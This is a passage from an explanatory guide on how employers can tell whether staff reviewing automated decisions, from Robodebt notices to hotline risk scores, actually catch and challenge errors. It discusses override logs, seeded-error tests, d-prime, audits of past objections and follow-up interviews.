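Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used a program to compare people's income in tax records with what they had reported to the social security agency. Discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

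The EDPS thinks these employees had the power and understanding to override the program, at least in theory. But they had a volume target, so time spent checking notices put them behind, and each successful objection left one fewer notice to count towards the target. Such a target makes staff less likely to notice errors, less inclined to object and less likely to succeed when they do.

Stopping one false notice also leaves the fault that produced it in place, and only someone with control over the program can repair that.

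Sometimes nobody who objects can change how an automated system is used. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. If objections have no chance of succeeding, they will lead to no corrections, however observant and outspoken the objectors are.

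Staff may also never learn whether their objections had any effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. They mostly felt autonomous in this task. But the lecturer wanted to be sure of the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw, and used it to update the assistant only once. The researchers redesigned the tutors' screens, which made the work more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. If surveyed, they would probably have said they were comfortable questioning the assistant, and an employer would not have learned their main complaint from that answer.

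### What an override rate can hide

An employer with an override log can check the survey against what staff did, but a low override rate can come from a good system or from frightened staff. These two invented hotlines have identical logs:

| | Good system | Cowed staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong scores | 25 | 200 |
| Wrong scores that staff overrode | 18 | 18 |
| Correct scores that staff overrode | 2 | 2 |
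| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Wrong scores that staff accepted | 7 | 182 |
| **Share of wrong scores caught** | **72%** | **9%** |

The manager can tell the two apart by taking 100 accepted scores at random and having someone check them. About one of the 100 would be wrong at the hotline with the good system, and about 19 at the other. The checker shouldn't see the original score until they have reached their own view, or they may repeat the worker's mistake.

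Counting the errors staff catch works only where someone can establish the right answer. A risk score is a prediction, and a high score might still have been right for a family that never comes to the county's attention again. It is easier to check whether the program used the right facts, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did when they recalculated the Allegheny scores.

In *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, the ICO expects organisations to log every override and the reason for it. A log should also include rejected objections. If a hotline records only the overrides that supervisors approve, a supervisor who refuses every request will appear to have a team with no doubts. Choosing a reason from a short list takes a few seconds and is less likely to put people off than writing a report.

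In 2019 the ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because a perfectly careful worker at the hotline with the good system would accept 97.5% of scores. If managers treat agreement alone as suspicious, staff will soon learn to override a few scores at random.

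### More reports from better teams

Counts of fault reports are just as easy to misread. In a 1996 study, Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and expected fewer in the better-run ones. Instead, the units with better leadership had higher rates of detected errors.

Edmondson's explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error figures, visited the units and found that they differed greatly in how openly staff discussed mistakes. The nurse who said you "get put on trial" worked in one of the less open units. Eight units are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a low error count doesn't necessarily mean that few errors were made.

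The same problem would arise with software. Suppose two shifts each receive 20 faulty scores, and one reports four while the other reports 12. On a chart of reported faults, the more vigilant shift looks three times as bad. If a manager asks that shift's supervisor to explain the high number, the shift will probably report fewer faults the next month.

If an employer makes it safer to report faults, it should expect the number of reports to rise at first. But reports would also rise if the software got worse, so the employer needs a separate measure of how many outputs are wrong, such as a regular check of a random sample.

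### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an employer places in the workflow, under safe conditions, to see whether staff catch it. Because the employer knows how many errors there were, it can calculate the share that staff caught. ICO's *Human review* suggests something similar, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option rather than a requirement.

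A hotline could build a test from 200 old calls whose scores someone has since recalculated. Workers would see the correct score for 160 of them and a wrong one for the other 40. The wrong scores would preferably have faults that the program has produced before, such as zeros in place of a family's history, because absurd errors would make the test too easy.

The test needs to include correct scores as well as wrong ones, because a worker who flags everything will catch every error. The hit rate is the share of wrong scores a worker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct scores they flag. Suppose Dennis takes the test alongside Frank, who thinks the whole program is rubbish.

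| | Wrong scores flagged, of 40 | Correct scores flagged, of 160 | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennis | 32 | 16 | 80% | 10% |
| Frank | 32 | 112 | 80% | 70% |

Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Dennis's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and Frank's is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. Someone who flagged scores at random would have a d′ of about zero.

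False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 real scores are wrong, Dennis would flag 16 of them, along with 98 correct ones. A supervisor who rejected most of his objections might well be right. Frank would flag 686 correct scores, and his supervisor would probably stop listening to him.

Catching an error doesn't mean correcting it, either. In the ear disease study described earlier, professors who rejected the AI's suggestion often still reached the wrong diagnosis. The test should therefore record what workers did when they didn't follow the score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, makes a similar distinction among wrong answers, counting a trainee's as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

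#### How many, and how often

One worker's results are not very informative. If someone catches eight of ten seeded errors, the Wilson formula gives a range of 49% to 94% for their underlying hit rate. The employer would make better use of the same effort by giving forty workers five errors each, which would produce 200 results for the hotline as a whole.

In the example, a fifth of the scores are wrong, which is probably far more than staff normally see, and people may become warier when errors are common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for flagging an image when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. Seeding errors at a realistic rate avoids this but takes much longer, because at 2% you need 2,000 cases to include 40 errors. Mixing a few practice cases into each week's work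 for a year is a reasonable compromise.

#### Which step failed

A worker who lets a seeded error through may have missed it, or may have noticed it and kept quiet. The employer can find out which by asking the worker, right after the case, whether they doubted the score. The plank experiment used the same method to separate people who were worried from people who weren't.

Flagging a score in a practice exercise takes little courage, so an ordinary test mainly measures whether staff notice errors. To test whether they would speak up, the exercise needs someone for them to disagree with, such as a colleague playing a busy supervisor who thinks the score looks fine.

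### The case against seeding errors

Some people object that seeded errors deceive staff, who rely on their employer to give them the best information it has. Employers usually respond by announcing the programme beforehand, agreeing the rules with staff representatives and revealing each error soon after the test. Staff then know that some outputs will be wrong, though not which. The warning may also make them check more carefully than usual, so the results would overstate how many errors they normally catch. Even so, it would be important to learn that staff missed half the errors after a warning, because they would probably miss at least as many without one.

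A more serious worry is that a falsely low score on a real call could leave a child in danger. No measurement justifies that risk, so a hotline should use only old or invented calls. Where the stakes are lower, as with a tool that drafts press releases, an employer could plant errors in live work if a second person holds the correct version and stops the wrong one before it goes out. The employer also has to remove the false data afterwards, in case the program later draws on it.

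Even a harmless test takes staff time. If forty workers each spend two hours on practice cases, together they have 80 fewer hours for calls.

Finally, seeding can damage trust. Staff who already fear their managers may see it as a trap, and finding a few planted errors could make people distrust good outputs. A supervisor might also dismiss a genuine objection as "one of the tests". Employers can reduce these problems by reporting results only by team, ruling out discipline for missed errors, and letting staff check immediately whether an output was planted.

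Those promises will not reassure staff who distrust their employer. If staff suspect that the survey isn't anonymous, it is better to start by checking a random sample of accepted outputs, which deceives nobody. Seeding errors can wait until the employer has acted on a few of the faults found by that check.

### Past objections and interviews

The employer can also follow up objections that staff have made. For each one, it needs to know how long the reply took, whether the decision changed, whether the objection was right and whether anyone fixed the underlying fault. It should also check what happened to the objector, because colleagues will have noticed if people who challenge scores keep getting worse shifts.

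If supervisors uphold 98% of objections, staff may be raising only the doubts they can prove and keeping the rest to themselves. A rate of 30% could mean that supervisors don't listen, or that staff raise honest doubts about a system that is usually right. Checking a sample of the rejected objections would help show which.

People affected by automated outputs can also object to them, and their complaints don't depend on whether staff are willing to speak up. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, advises organisations to analyse the results of human reviews when people challenge automated decisions. If reviewers regularly change the decisions, the system may be faulty. Where staff had supposedly checked the outputs already, the changes would also mean that staff had missed errors or let them pass. Complaints reveal only some of these errors, because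 a rejected job applicant may never learn that a score was involved.

Interviews are the best way to find out why something happened. It helps to begin with particular cases from the log, such as one score the worker overrode and one they accepted after a long pause. "What did you see when you opened this file?" is easier to answer than a general question about attitudes. The interviewer should come from outside the team. In the study of the eight tutors, the researchers had no part in running the course, so that the tutors could speak openly.

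### Comfort against detection

Anonymous survey answers can't be matched to individual test results, so the employer has to compare shifts or teams. In this table, high detection means a team catches most seeded errors without many false alarms.

| Comfort | Detection | Likely situation | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Staff can spot errors and feel able to raise them | Check that their objections change outcomes, and test again after each major software update |
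| High | Low | Staff would object but rarely see a reason to, like Joan | Give them more time and information, let them read the file before the score, and tell them afterwards which scores were wrong |
| Low | High | Staff see the errors, but raising them is unpleasant or risky, as it is for Dennis | Find out what happened to past objectors, and change the approval rule or the supervisor's behaviour |
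| Low | Low | Staff neither spot errors nor feel able to raise them | Have someone outside the team check outputs, and limit what the system decides until both problems improve |

The second row is the easiest to overlook, because an employer that runs only the survey will see a good result and stop there. More encouragement to speak up won't help that team. In the third row, training in spotting errors would waste money and might insult people who already spot them.

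Teams near the middle don't belong in any row. An eight-person shift that caught 22 of 40 seeded errors could easily catch 27 next time. The employer should therefore decide what counts as high and low before seeing the results, and repeat the test before replacing a supervisor.
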